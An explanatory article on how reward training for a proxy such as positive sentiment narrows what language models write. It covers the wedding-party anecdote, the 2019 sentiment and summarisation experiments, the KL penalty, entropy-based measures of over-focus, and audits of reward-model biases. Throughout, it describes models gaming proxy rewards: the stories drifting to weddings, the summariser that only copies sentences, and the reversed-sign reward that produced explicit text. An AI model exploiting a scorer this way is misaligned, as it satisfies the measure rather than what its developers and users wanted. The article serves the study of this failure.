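# Reward-driven over-focus: how training for a proxy such as positive sentiment narrows what a language model writes about

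## The wedding-party model and how it was trained

Reward-driven over-focus is a fault that some language models develop in training. A language model writes text by estimating which word is likely to come next. Developers often train it further to produce text that gets high scores, which they use as a proxy for something they want from the writing, such as cheerfulness or helpfulness. If a few subjects get the best scores, the model may start writing about them even when the request has nothing to do with them. The best-known example is an OpenAI model whose stories kept ending in wedding parties.

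The story became public in November 2022 in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022). Paul Christiano, who had worked on this kind of training at OpenAI, had told it to a pseudonymous researcher. OpenAI staff had trained a GPT model, one of the company's language models, against a scorer for positive sentiment, which is roughly how happy or approving a text sounds. They accidentally overoptimised it, pushing the score past the point where a higher score meant better writing. Whatever opening the staff supplied, the model's continuation arrived at a wedding party, evidently because wedding parties scored higher than any other subject.

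The model usually moved its stories to a wedding party through a transition that fit the plot. At least once, it instead ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. Janus read this as a possible hint of power-seeking.

### How good the evidence is

All of this is second-hand. Janus calls it an anecdote and introduces it with the words "something like this", so the details may be wrong. Christiano said that the staff had tried only openings from a dataset of fiction, so nobody knows how the model would have responded to other prompts, such as a recipe or a tax question. As far as he knew, OpenAI never investigated further. No samples from the model seem to have been released, and no paper describes it. The nature of the accident is also unclear. Christiano has since suggested that the scorer was weak and probably classified weddings as positive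 with more confidence than other happy events. In giving that explanation, he did not dispute Janus's version.

The post also calls for caution because most of it concerns a different OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, which Janus mistakenly believed was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method in which human judgments supply the score. Janus had discussed the model on that assumption with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting, and later added a correction at the top of the post. The wedding story does not depend on the assumption, since it concerns another model and comes from someone who worked at OpenAI. But it is still one person's recollection, and retellings have added no further evidence. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* says the weddings appeared "whenever the model was given a prompt", which is a broader claim than a test on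 fiction can support.

The nearest published work is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano. The team at OpenAI rewarded a GPT-2 model for positive sentiment and gave it openings from BookCorpus, a collection of books. Despite the similar setup, nothing in the paper shows that the wedding model was one of these runs. No wedding party appears in the published sentiment samples, and the continuations were only 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A sentence or two is hardly enough room for one story to end and another to begin. A later or unreported experiment seems at least as likely.

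The paper does describe a different accident. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text the scorer rated lowest, while a second reversal in the same bug kept the text in natural English. The people rating the samples had been told to give sexually explicit passages very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when the run had finished, as OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) also recounts. This does not confirm the wedding story, but it makes it easier to believe, because a team that included Christiano had seen a mistake with a sentiment reward produce readable text about a single subject. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports the company's investigation of a later case, in which its models kept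 putting goblins into their metaphors.

### What a language model does with a prompt

In one of the openings from the 2019 experiments, a woman called Pearl and her companions want to help some villagers who are terrified of a gang. At the police station, the three of them walk up to the counter, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The text stops there, and the model has to continue it.

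A text given to a model this way is called a prompt. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which, as UBC Economics explains, depends on the preceding words. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The tokens added this way form a continuation. The same prompt can produce many different continuations, and the probability of each is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers who train models by reward call the model a policy because it acts as a rule that determines how likely each possible continuation is.

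Ziegler and colleagues printed three continuations of Pearl's story from the model before it was trained with any reward. In one, Pearl introduces herself and her friend Mike. In another, "the one in charge" asks whether they may speak to the police officer, and the third opens with an offer of help. All three are ordinary ways to continue such a scene. Janus compares a prompt given to such a model to a window onto possible worlds, where each sample shows a different world consistent with the words so far. The visit to the police may go well or badly, about as often as the model's training text would lead one to expect.

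Predicting text is a different task from writing what a developer or user wants, and a model trained only on the first often does the second poorly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, also at OpenAI, observed that making a language model bigger does not by itself make it better at following its user's intent, and that large models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. Human feedback is a way to train a model to write the text people want.

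### How human choices become a score

The goal in the sentiment experiment was to continue the story in a positive and happy way. Nobody can write a formula for that, so the team used labellers hired through the company Scale AI, who read an opening with four possible continuations and picked the happiest. The team told them to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the mood implied by the events. The team had tried asking for ratings from one to ten, but labellers used the scale differently and their ratings drifted over time. Labellers were more consistent when choosing the best of four, though agreement was still low. Two labellers picked the same continuation 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

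People are too slow to judge the millions of samples that training consumes. The team therefore fitted a second network, the reward model, to about 5,000 of these choices. It takes an opening and a continuation and returns one number, and the fitting procedure adjusts it until the continuations that labellers chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. From then on it can score text that no person has read. For Pearl's story it should give a constable who is delighted to have visitors a higher number than one who tells them to wait. (Janus's account does not specify whether the wedding model's scorer came from human choices like these or from a ready-made sentiment classifier, which the 2019 team also tried.)

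In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy writes a continuation and the reward model scores it. If the score is better than expected, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make that continuation a little more probable; if the score is worse, it makes the continuation a little less probable. In the 2019 work this happened over two million continuations. No one showed the policy a correct ending to Pearl's story. It received scores only for endings it had written itself, so training made the ones that scored well more probable.

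One adjustment also affects more than one continuation, because the same internal numbers produce the probabilities for every prompt. A change that makes the constable friendlier can make other characters friendlier in other stories. Riedl, a researcher whom Northeastern University (2026) interviewed about the goblins in ChatGPT, says the signal gives more reward to answers that look like one example than to answers that look like another. A developer may have a whole manner of writing in mind, while the training reinforces a word that the rewarded answers share.

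Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, according to OpenAI, so by their standard the method worked. In the trained model's three police station scenes, the constable turns to the visitors with a smile, stands up and smiles because he is pleased to see them, or smiles and waves them in. The paper prints nine sentiment samples from each model, across three openings. A smile appears in seven of the trained model's samples and in none of the original model's. Nine samples are very few, and smiling is a fair response to a request for happy text, so this is much weaker evidence of over-focus than the wedding parties. Still, Pearl's three scenes vary visibly less than they did before training.

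### Why the score is not the aim

Training raises a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. For Pearl's story, they presumably wanted a next passage that was both good and happy. But the labellers judged only a sentence or two at a time, mainly for mood, and the reward model learned to approximate those judgments from a limited number of noisy examples. Each step departs somewhat from what the designers wanted, and training uses only the resulting score.

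Suppose the continuation drops the villagers and has the constable lead everyone off to a wedding party. This is poor storytelling, because the reader wanted to know about the gang, but it may be excellent happy text, and happiness is all the scorer measures. The scorer also rates each continuation separately, so it does not penalize the hundredth wedding in a row. A person reading many samples would notice the repetition within minutes.

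The 2019 project ran into the same gap when it moved from stories to summaries. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but gave them no instructions about copying. A sentence copied whole from an article is usually accurate, and it is quick to check whether a sentence has been copied. The trained model became what the researchers called a "smart copier". When it summarised news articles, 98% of the sentences in its summaries came straight from the source. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The researchers disagreed, and concluded that the labellers had been rewarding something other than the quality the team had in mind.

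Goodhart's law, the usual name for the general pattern, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* begins its treatment of over-optimisation with this law. Across ordinary stories, happy-sounding text and good cheerful writing may go together often enough for the first to serve as a measure of the second. Training then searches for the text that scores highest on that measure, whether or not it resembles an ordinary story. In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert lists the results in early chatbots: stock phrases, hedging, needless apologies and, in one extreme case, the word "JavaScript" over and over.

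### What the KL penalty is for

Developers knew about this danger from the start and added a safeguard. They keep a copy of the model from before reward training, called the reference model, and penalize the policy for moving away from it. They measure the distance with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the policy's own continuations. The size of this KL penalty also depends on a setting, β, that the developers choose. A smaller β gives the reward more influence over the policy.

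In the police station scene, the penalty works roughly as follows. The reference model already gives a fairly high probability to a smiling constable, so the policy can make him much more likely and incur only a small penalty. The reference model would almost never write a wedding party at this point in the story. A policy that produced one every time would incur a large penalty, and the switch would be worth making only if the extra happiness score exceeded that penalty.

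Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for including the penalty. It preserves some variety, because a policy that always wrote the same thing would be far from the reference model. It also keeps the policy's text close to the samples from the original model that the labellers had judged. The reward model was trained on those samples, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. The last reason is the most relevant to the weddings. Because the labellers were judging style, the team relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. Sticking to Pearl's story therefore depended mainly on the penalty, and the reward did little to enforce it.

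For the sentiment runs, the team adjusted β during training to hold the divergence from the reference model at about 10 nats. At that divergence, a typical continuation from the trained policy is about 22,000 times more likely under that policy than under the reference model. Spread over 24 tokens, this is a factor of about 1.5 per token, and the continuations still read like fiction.

A policy trained on an automatic sentiment score alone, with no divergence penalty, produced nearly the same string of exclamation marks and disconnected words for three unrelated openings, and the scorer rated this as 99.97% positive. The wedding model was evidently in an intermediate state, since its sentences and most of its transitions made sense but the subject of the prompt no longer mattered. A weak penalty could produce that, and so could other mistakes in the set-up. Neither the β of the wedding model's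 run nor its divergence has been made public.

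## What counts as over-focus

A model is over-focused if its output concentrates on a few topics or motifs across unrelated prompts that do not call for them, and if the reward used in training caused this. Writing about weddings when asked for a wedding speech does not count, because the prompt calls for it. If a model brings up weddings everywhere because its training text came mostly from bridal magazines, that does not count either, because the reward did not cause it.

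Researchers usually discuss the wedding model under the heading of mode collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse* uses the term for the loss of creativity or variety in many models after RLHF or instruction tuning. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses it for the drop in the diversity of a model's samples after reinforcement learning, and adds that this drop can be good or bad depending on the case. A model loses nothing of value, for instance, by giving the same correct answer to a sum every time. A model can also lose much of its variety without over-focusing. For example, it might write only rhyming poems but still answer a tax question with tax law.

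### Topics and motifs

Over-focus can change what a text is about or only what it contains. In the wedding stories, weddings displaced the original plot. The goblins in OpenAI's later models were a motif that recurred in answers that otherwise did what the user asked. OpenAI remarked that a single goblin could be harmless or even charming. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares many answers.

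Stories and answers require different measures of over-focus. A story usually has one main topic, so an investigator can sort a thousand stories by topic and count how many fall under each. An answer can contain several motifs or none, so it is more useful to compare the share of answers that contain a given motif before and after reward training.

Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose raters like compliments, and training on their ratings produces a model that praises every user. The reward caused this behaviour, and it appears everywhere, but it is a fault other than over-focus because only an attitude towards the user repeats. The model can praise a sonnet for its rhythm and a spreadsheet for its tidy formulas without the two answers sharing a subject or phrase. If the same model opened every answer by calling the question brilliant, that phrase would be a motif, like the goblins. The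 distinction is partly a convention, but it is also practical, since a word count will detect the phrase but may miss the attitude.

### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

The condition about unrelated prompts can be made exact with a standard identity from information theory. Let X be the prompt and T the topic of the text that the model writes in response. Then

H(T) = H(T|X) + I(T;X).

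H(T) is the entropy of the topic, a measure in bits of how hard it is to guess the topic of a text without seeing the prompt. It equals the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all topics, where p is the share of texts on each topic. Four equally common topics give 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. If every text has the same topic, the entropy is zero.

H(T|X) is the average uncertainty about the topic T once the prompt X is known. It measures the variety a user would see by running one prompt many times. The mutual information, I(T;X), is how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the topic. If it is zero, the prompt has no influence on the topic.

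Take four equally likely prompts: the opening of a crime story, a sea story, a school story and a wedding story. Suppose that the model stays with the prompt's own topic 70% of the time and moves to each of the other three topics 10% of the time. Over all prompts the four topics come up equally often, so H(T) is 2 bits. Within one prompt the entropy is 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits. The remaining 0.64 bits are the mutual information. Other models would produce different figures:

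| What the model does | Overall variety, in bits | Variety within a prompt | Influence of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually keeps to the prompt's topic | 2.00 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Always keeps to the prompt's topic | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Always writes about weddings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Picks a topic at random, ignoring the prompt | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Writes about weddings half the time, otherwise usually keeps to the prompt's topic | 1.55 | 1.29 | 0.26 |

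A model with one stock topic per prompt and a model that always writes about weddings both have zero variety within a prompt. Someone who ran a single prompt a hundred times on either model would get a hundred texts on the same topic and could not tell which kind of model it was. The difference appears only across prompts, where the first model has an overall variety of 2 bits and the wedding model has zero.

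Partial over-focus is even easier to miss. When weddings take over half the stories, the prompt's influence falls by more than half, but the average variety within a prompt falls only slightly, from 1.36 to 1.29 bits. For the crime, sea and school prompts, variety rises to 1.44 bits because the model now divides its stories mainly between the expected topic and weddings.

Over-focus requires a model's topics to become less varied overall across prompts that call for different things. Weak influence of the prompt on the topic is not enough to show it, because a model that picks topics at random ignores its prompts but favours no topic. The measured variety depends on which prompts the investigator chooses and how finely they divide the topics. A single category called "celebrations", for example, would hide a shift from birthdays to weddings.

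Entropy can rise as a model becomes over-focused on a motif. If goblins go from appearing in no answers to one answer in ten, the entropy of "goblin or no goblin" rises from zero to 0.47 bits, which looks like a gain in variety. Detecting over-focus on a motif therefore requires comparing the rates at which it appears.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety within and across prompts in a model that summarised Reddit posts. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, then compared summaries of the same post for variety within a prompt and one summary from each post for variety across prompts. On two of three measures, the RLHF model had much less variety within a prompt than a model trained only on example summaries. The reduction across prompts was much smaller on those two measures. On the third,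 which is based on whether sentences contradict or imply each other, the models did not differ meaningfully within or across prompts.

The team took the small drop across prompts as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF can lead a model to produce one kind of text whatever the input. But this is weak evidence of over-focus, because the post largely determines a summary's topic, and the measures would detect a uniform style as readily as a recurring subject.

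### Stock answers and favourite numbers

*Mysteries of mode collapse* focuses on text-davinci-002, a model long out of use. When asked "are bugs real?", the model almost always replied that the question had no one answer and that individuals had to decide for themselves. It often gave the next token of this reply more than 99% probability. OpenAI's older davinci model, which had no instruction training, gave varied replies.

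Janus then changed words partway through the reply and let the model continue. The text adapted to the change for a while, then usually returned to nearly the same ending. In one test, Janus inserted a claim that people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, and the final sentence was still word for word the same. Janus called such an ending an attractor, a pattern the text returns to even after someone disturbs it. Janus also tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. At 1.4 the reply hardly changed, and at 1.9 it soon broke down into nonsense.

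This is an extreme loss of variety within a prompt, but it is not over-focus, because other prompts led to other attractors. For example, a humorous story about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot kept ending with the narrator walking out. Janus made the same distinction, calling the wedding attractor global and those of text-davinci-002 dependent on the prompt. The question "are AIs real?" was an intermediate case, as it drew almost the same reply as the question about bugs. If that reply had also spread to recipes and sea stories, it would have met the condition about unrelated prompts. Janus speculated that RLHF may first produce separate attractors that merge into one with more training, but the post includes no experiment that tracks a model through this change.

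The cause is also uncertain, since Janus's correction rules out RLHF. In a note, OpenAI said only that it had used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on samples that people had rated highly. Human ratings therefore influenced which text the model learned from, but its training had no reinforcement learning stage.

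When Janus asked the same model for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly preferred 97, while davinci's choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42. Rewording the prompt could change the model's favourite, usually to 33 or 42, and the probability of its top choice ranged from about 10% to 70%. This does not count as over-focus either, because every prompt asked for a number. The number 97 would have been a motif if it had also begun to appear in unrelated writing, such as recipes and love letters.

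Current models still do this. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every possible answer, without sampling, for 15 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning made the choice of number less even in all 15 pairs. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the tuned version of one small Google model, gemma-3-4b, gave 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places once the start of its answer had been fixed. But tuning did not give the models a shared new favourite. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, so a reward that favoured one particular number would be a poor explanation.

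Stock ideas for a single prompt are just as common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Among the answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy) was 1.86. The answers are heavily concentrated, but a river is a reasonable response to that request, and the result does not show that models bring up rivers in other contexts.

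Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim that language models have become alike in their open-ended writing. The earlier study had treated a similarity score of 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged, but they found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with clearly different ideas passed that mark because they answered the same prompt. A claim of over-focus also needs a fair baseline, and the natural one is the reference model's output on the same prompts.

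### What token entropy misses

In March 2023 researchers at Conjecture, the AI company where Janus had done the original work, tested whether RLHF was responsible for mode collapse. They used text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and defined mode collapse as a sharp rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output. The preference for 97 did not reappear. The base model, davinci, which had received neither kind of further training, had the lowest entropy on one prompt, and the researchers saw no consistent pattern across four prompts. The narrator who kept walking out also appeared in davinci's stories, but the researchers ran that test at a low temperature, which itself reduces variety.

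They argued that this made sense because RLHF includes a KL penalty and ordinary fine-tuning usually does not. The evidence was thin, because OpenAI's interface did not show the probabilities of all tokens and the researchers could try only a few prompts. They acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published after they finished their write-up, described an RLHF model that was less well calibrated than its base model. Their result still counts against the view that RLHF always makes a model more repetitive than other kinds of fine-tuning.

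A commenter replied that the entropy of single tokens might be the wrong thing to measure. A chess grandmaster facing a weak opponent may have many good moves at each turn, all of which lead to a win. Similarly, the wedding model could have had many options for each word, perhaps more than usual, while every story ended in the same place. The commenter suggested comparing whole texts by meaning. One of the researchers had already tried this with an OpenAI tool but gave up because it rated similar completions as far apart.

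A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose a story is 500 tokens long and each token carries 2 bits of uncertainty on average, for a total of 1,000 bits. In the four-topic example, the choice of topic accounts for only 1.36 of those bits. A model that always wrote about weddings but varied its wording just as much would lose less than 0.003 bits per token, too little for an ordinary test of token entropy to detect. This problem hardly arises when a model is asked for a random number, because the answer is about one token long and its entropy is the quantity of interest.

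Real RLHF models also tend to vary their wording less. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base and RLHF models, with the sampling adjusted so that both produced a similar variety of short phrases. Still, about a quarter of the RLHF answers to a prompt shared an identical passage roughly a sentence long. The overlap was greatest near the beginning and the end, so answers that differed in the middle tended to become similar again. This fits the reader's point that ordinary measures of variety can miss answers that end in the same place. But the RLHF model also gave its most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing its own text, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. Measuring token entropy would therefore have detected some narrowing here, but not whether answers to different prompts were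 converging.

### Whether the reward is responsible

The output alone cannot show that a reward caused the concentration. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made GPT-2-XL write about weddings without training it further. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The team recorded the activations for the word "weddings", subtracted those for a blank prompt, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued other text. When they did this at the best layer, over 90% of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% normally. In a related demonstration, the model continued an opening about going up to a friend by describing a wedding-themed show.

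A reader who saw only these continuations could easily mistake them for the work of an over-focused model, because they concentrate on one topic that the prompts did not ask for. But no reward caused this focus, so the remedy would be different. Removing the added numbers restores GPT-2-XL at once, whereas the wedding model's habit was part of the model itself.

Reward training can also make a model ignore its prompts even when the reward favours no particular content. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) used the identity above to split the variety in the reasoning that models write during multi-step tasks. They found models whose reasoning looked varied within each prompt but hardly depended on which prompt it was, a fault they call template collapse. They attribute this to too little direction from the reward, which is nearly the reverse of the explanation for the weddings. When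 a model's attempts at a task all earn about the same reward, the KL penalty and a bonus for variety dominate the training. Both act in the same way on every prompt, so the model's reasoning differs less from one prompt to another.

Reward training is only one of several stages in making a commercial model, so a loss of variety may come from another. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares one-word answers from 105 models, places the shift before the stage where developers optimise for preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that, averaged over 15 tasks, models trained by reward directly from a base model kept more variety than models that went through the full training sequence. The directly trained models kept 99% of the base model's variety on average when rewarded for following instructions, and 88% when rewarded for writing code.

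The most direct way to establish what caused a model's favourite topic is to train the same model again with a different reward and see whether the topic changes. Nobody is known to have done this with the wedding model. Classifying it as a case of over-focus therefore relies on the inference that a positive-sentiment reward would favour weddings over every other happy subject.

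## Why a sentiment score favours one topic

Janus had observed that text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, while the wedding model had one attractor for all of them. Christiano traced the difference to what OpenAI had optimised each model for. Text-davinci-002 was optimised to do what the user asked, and the best answer to one request, such as a question about bugs, usually fails another, such as a request for a lasagne recipe. The wedding model only had to write a continuation with positive sentiment, as scored by a weak predictor. Christiano thought this predictor was probably much more confident about weddings than about other positive events, so a wedding would get the highest score however the story started.

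He worded this as a guess and gave no scores to support it. The 2019 sentiment experiments at least give an example of this kind of predictor.

### Two scorers for happy text

Ziegler and colleagues built two sentiment scores. One came from a small classifier, a network that sorts texts into categories. They trained it on an equal number of positive and negative Amazon customer reviews to tell the two kinds apart. The reward for a story was the classifier's log odds that the text was a positive review. They called this a mock task because the classifier stood in for a human labeller. Because the reward was known, they could check how many judgments the method needed. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked nearly as well as using the classifier's score directly.

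The other scorer was the reward model fitted to people's choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation. If r₁ to r₄ are the scores of the four candidates, the reward model predicts that a labeller will pick candidate 1 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)),

and the fitting raises this probability for the candidates that labellers actually picked. Only differences between continuations of the same opening count. No labeller ever weighed a wedding in one story against a rescue in another. The candidates also came from the model before reward training, so labellers had few chances to reject a wedding that did not belong.

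The written instructions did not ask for continuations that suited the opening, but labellers also learned from about 50 comparisons the researchers had made, which may have given them some sense of what suited it.

The team compared the trained models using 1,024 openings from books it had set aside for testing. For each opening, three labellers saw two continuations from each of two models, and the majority decided. The model trained on 5,000 human comparisons beat the classifier-trained model on 77% of openings and the untrained model on 88%. Collecting 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

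The 77% result shows that the text the classifier scored as positive was not what people meant by positive text. Some of the published continuations from the classifier-trained model sound like product reviews, which suggests a reason. In one, a character describing a local politician adds, "I love that story. You should read it again." In another, someone in a tense scene declares that they love the whole room.

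Neither percentage measures which topics the models wrote about. The labellers judged happiness one opening at a time, so a model that wrote about a wedding after all 1,024 openings could have won every comparison. None of the nine published samples from the classifier-trained model mentions a wedding. It is also not obvious that a classifier trained on Amazon reviews would favour weddings, because reviewers may mention one when praising a dress or when complaining that it arrived late.

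### Why log odds keep rising

If a classifier gives a text probability p of being positive, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50%, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Above 90%, each tenfold drop in 1 − p adds about 2.3, and the log odds have no upper limit.

Readers would find texts scored at 99% and 99.97% plainly positive, but the log odds rise from 4.6 to about 8.0 between them, more than they rise between 90% and 99%. If the team had used the probability itself as the reward, the increase from 99% to 99.97% would have added less than 0.01 to the reward, and training would have done little to push the model towards it.

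Log odds therefore measure how certain the classifier is that a text is positive, not how happy the events are. Certainty grows with the number of positive signs. A smiling constable is one sign, while a wedding party has music, dancing, flowers, speeches and two people in love. This might also explain how a wedding could outscore a rescue that most readers would find more joyful. A rescue story has to mention the danger, and each mention counts as evidence that the text is negative. No one has checked this on the wedding model's scorer, but it is the kind of mistake to expect from a "weak predictor".

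Scores learned from human choices also have no upper limit. In the formula above, a score difference of 2.3 means labellers pick one continuation ten times as often as another. But disagreement among labellers, which was considerable in 2019, limits these differences.

### The argument in four premises

Christiano's explanation works if four things were true of the wedding model:

1. The opening had little influence on which topic scored best.
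2. The score differed more between topics than between good and bad treatments of one topic.
3. A story could reach the favoured topic from most openings.
4. Training pressed hard enough to take it there.

A simple sum makes the claims about the score exact. Let x be the opening and t the topic of the continuation, and write the score as

r = a(x) + b(t) + c(x, t) + q.

Here a(x) is the opening's contribution to the score, b(t) is the topic's contribution whatever the opening, c(x, t) is a bonus or penalty for how well the topic suits this opening, and q covers everything else about the text, including how well it is written. The terrified villagers in the opening of Pearl's story lower the score of every continuation by the same amount, so a(x) does not affect which continuation scores highest.

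Suppose a wedding earns b = 8, a friendly constable earns b = 5, and c and q are zero. The wedding then scores 3 points more than the constable, whether the story is set at a police station or at sea. A reward for answering the request makes c the dominant term. If a wedding loses 6 points whenever it wasn't requested, the constable scores higher in the police station story, and the wedding scores higher only when it was requested.

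Training pressure depends more on the KL penalty and the length of the run than on the scorer. The team measured the general effect in the 2019 experiments, where the reward kept rising as they let the policy move further from the reference model. It is not known how far the wedding model moved.

### Does the opening change the winner?

A competent judge of happiness would consider the opening, since a party straight after a massacre is not happy. Both 2019 scorers received the opening along with the continuation, so the necessary information was available. Current reward models certainly use the opening.

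The clearest test comes from Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The team had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, which ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words with positive sentiment scored higher, but words with negative sentiment scored higher when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

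But these ten models learned from judgments about which answer to a prompt was better, so they are on the other side of Christiano's contrast. Nothing in a pure sentiment score would put "murder" above "love" for either question. Even among the ten models, Christian and colleagues found a few words that scored well as both the best and the worst thing, including the evasive "depends", the refusal "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Such words are one-word counterparts of the wedding party, because they score highly whichever question they answer.

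*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) used reward models to choose the best of several solutions to a maths problem. Removing the problem from the input made little difference to how well they chose, while pairing the solutions with the wrong problem made their choices worst. A scorer can therefore work without the prompt and still penalise a mismatch between prompt and response. A wedding party at a police counter looks like a mismatch unless the story leads up to it. The transitions that Janus described might have avoided such a penalty, although the KL penalty alone could explain them.

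Researchers have measured the prompt's influence on reward models trained on helpfulness and found it substantial. We can only conjecture that the prompt had little influence on the wedding model's scorer, but the conjecture is reasonable because the aim was happy text, and the 2019 team relied on the KL penalty to keep text relevant.

### Topic against treatment

Training selects for high-scoring texts, and a topic with a high average score need not contain the highest-scoring text. A policy could make the police station scene happier and happier, with hugs, laughter and good news from the village, until it outscored an ordinary wedding. This is the most serious difficulty for Christiano's explanation, since log odds have no upper limit. When Ziegler's team trained without a KL penalty, the texts with near-maximal scores were gibberish with no topic. At most, weddings scored best among texts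 that still read like stories.

The one-word scores give this objection some support. Consider two small reward models from the same developer, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.2:

| Answer to "the greatest thing ever" | Gemma-based model | Answer | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| love | 4.34 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| wonder | 4.09 | love | 2.28 |

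Near the top of the scale, the form of an answer can affect its score as much as its subject does. In the Gemma-based model, putting "love" in capitals adds 0.22, nearly as much as the 0.25 that separates "love" from "wonder". In the Llama-based model, the capitals add almost a full point, nine times the gap between "freedom" and "LOVE".

Other features of the same scores support the premise. The scores were skewed upwards in all ten models, with most words low and a few well above them. When the question asked for the greatest thing, the score was more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. A scorer that separates positive words this finely is more likely to score one of them clearly above the rest.

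Researchers who audit reward models on longer answers mostly find preferences about manner. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained partly on 160,800 pairs of dialogues collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each dialogue for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the reward. Sentiment was among the five strongest, along with harmlessness, protecting privacy, helpfulness and eloquence. They also had another model reword some dialogues without changing their meaning. When the rewording changed how positive a text sounded, the odds that the reward model would stop matching the human choice rose by 12% to 13%. No other feature they tested had a significant effect.

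So a general reward for helpful and harmless answers can include an unintended reward for sentiment. The effect of tone was modest, however, and the reward model was small, at 435 million parameters. Some of the labels also varied with the language model that assigned them.

Stronger reward models have similar faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work to remove them. They also found biases towards particular models' styles and answer orders. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that automatically searches for such preferences. Applied to 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, it found six, including preferences for needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

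Reward models may favour certain topics even when an audit finds no such preference. Two answers to one request usually share its topic, so an audit that compares them cannot detect how the topic itself affects the score. *SEAL* has the same limitation, because its calculation removes whatever the two dialogues in a pair have in common. OpenAI's audit of its reward for a nerdy style is an exception because it started from a known motif, goblins.

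Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took prompts with several answers each, where people had rated the answers for helpfulness, and measured how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts. The share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings of the same answers.

The difference could be a harmless a(x), with some prompts raising or lowering every answer's score. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced all the prompts with one generic instruction and scored the answers again. For every scorer, the scores still clustered substantially by original prompt. The same was true of two current commercial models they used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, whose shares changed by less than 0.06. Since the scorers no longer saw the original prompts, the clustering must have come from something that answers to the same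 prompt have in common.

Topic is an obvious possible explanation for the difference in scores, but so are length, format and difficulty, and the experiment did not separate them. Human opinion does not explain the difference. On a related set of answers, a prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts, and at −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic prompt.

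The usual way of fitting reward models allows such preferences because it compares answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of those answers' scores doesn't change the fit, and the same is true of the formula from 2019. If the answers in every comparison share a topic, the data barely constrain b(t), and a policy that learns to change the subject can get whatever value the reward model assigns to the new topic. The Amazon classifier, by contrast, scored each review separately, so it had to learn which subjects go with praise.

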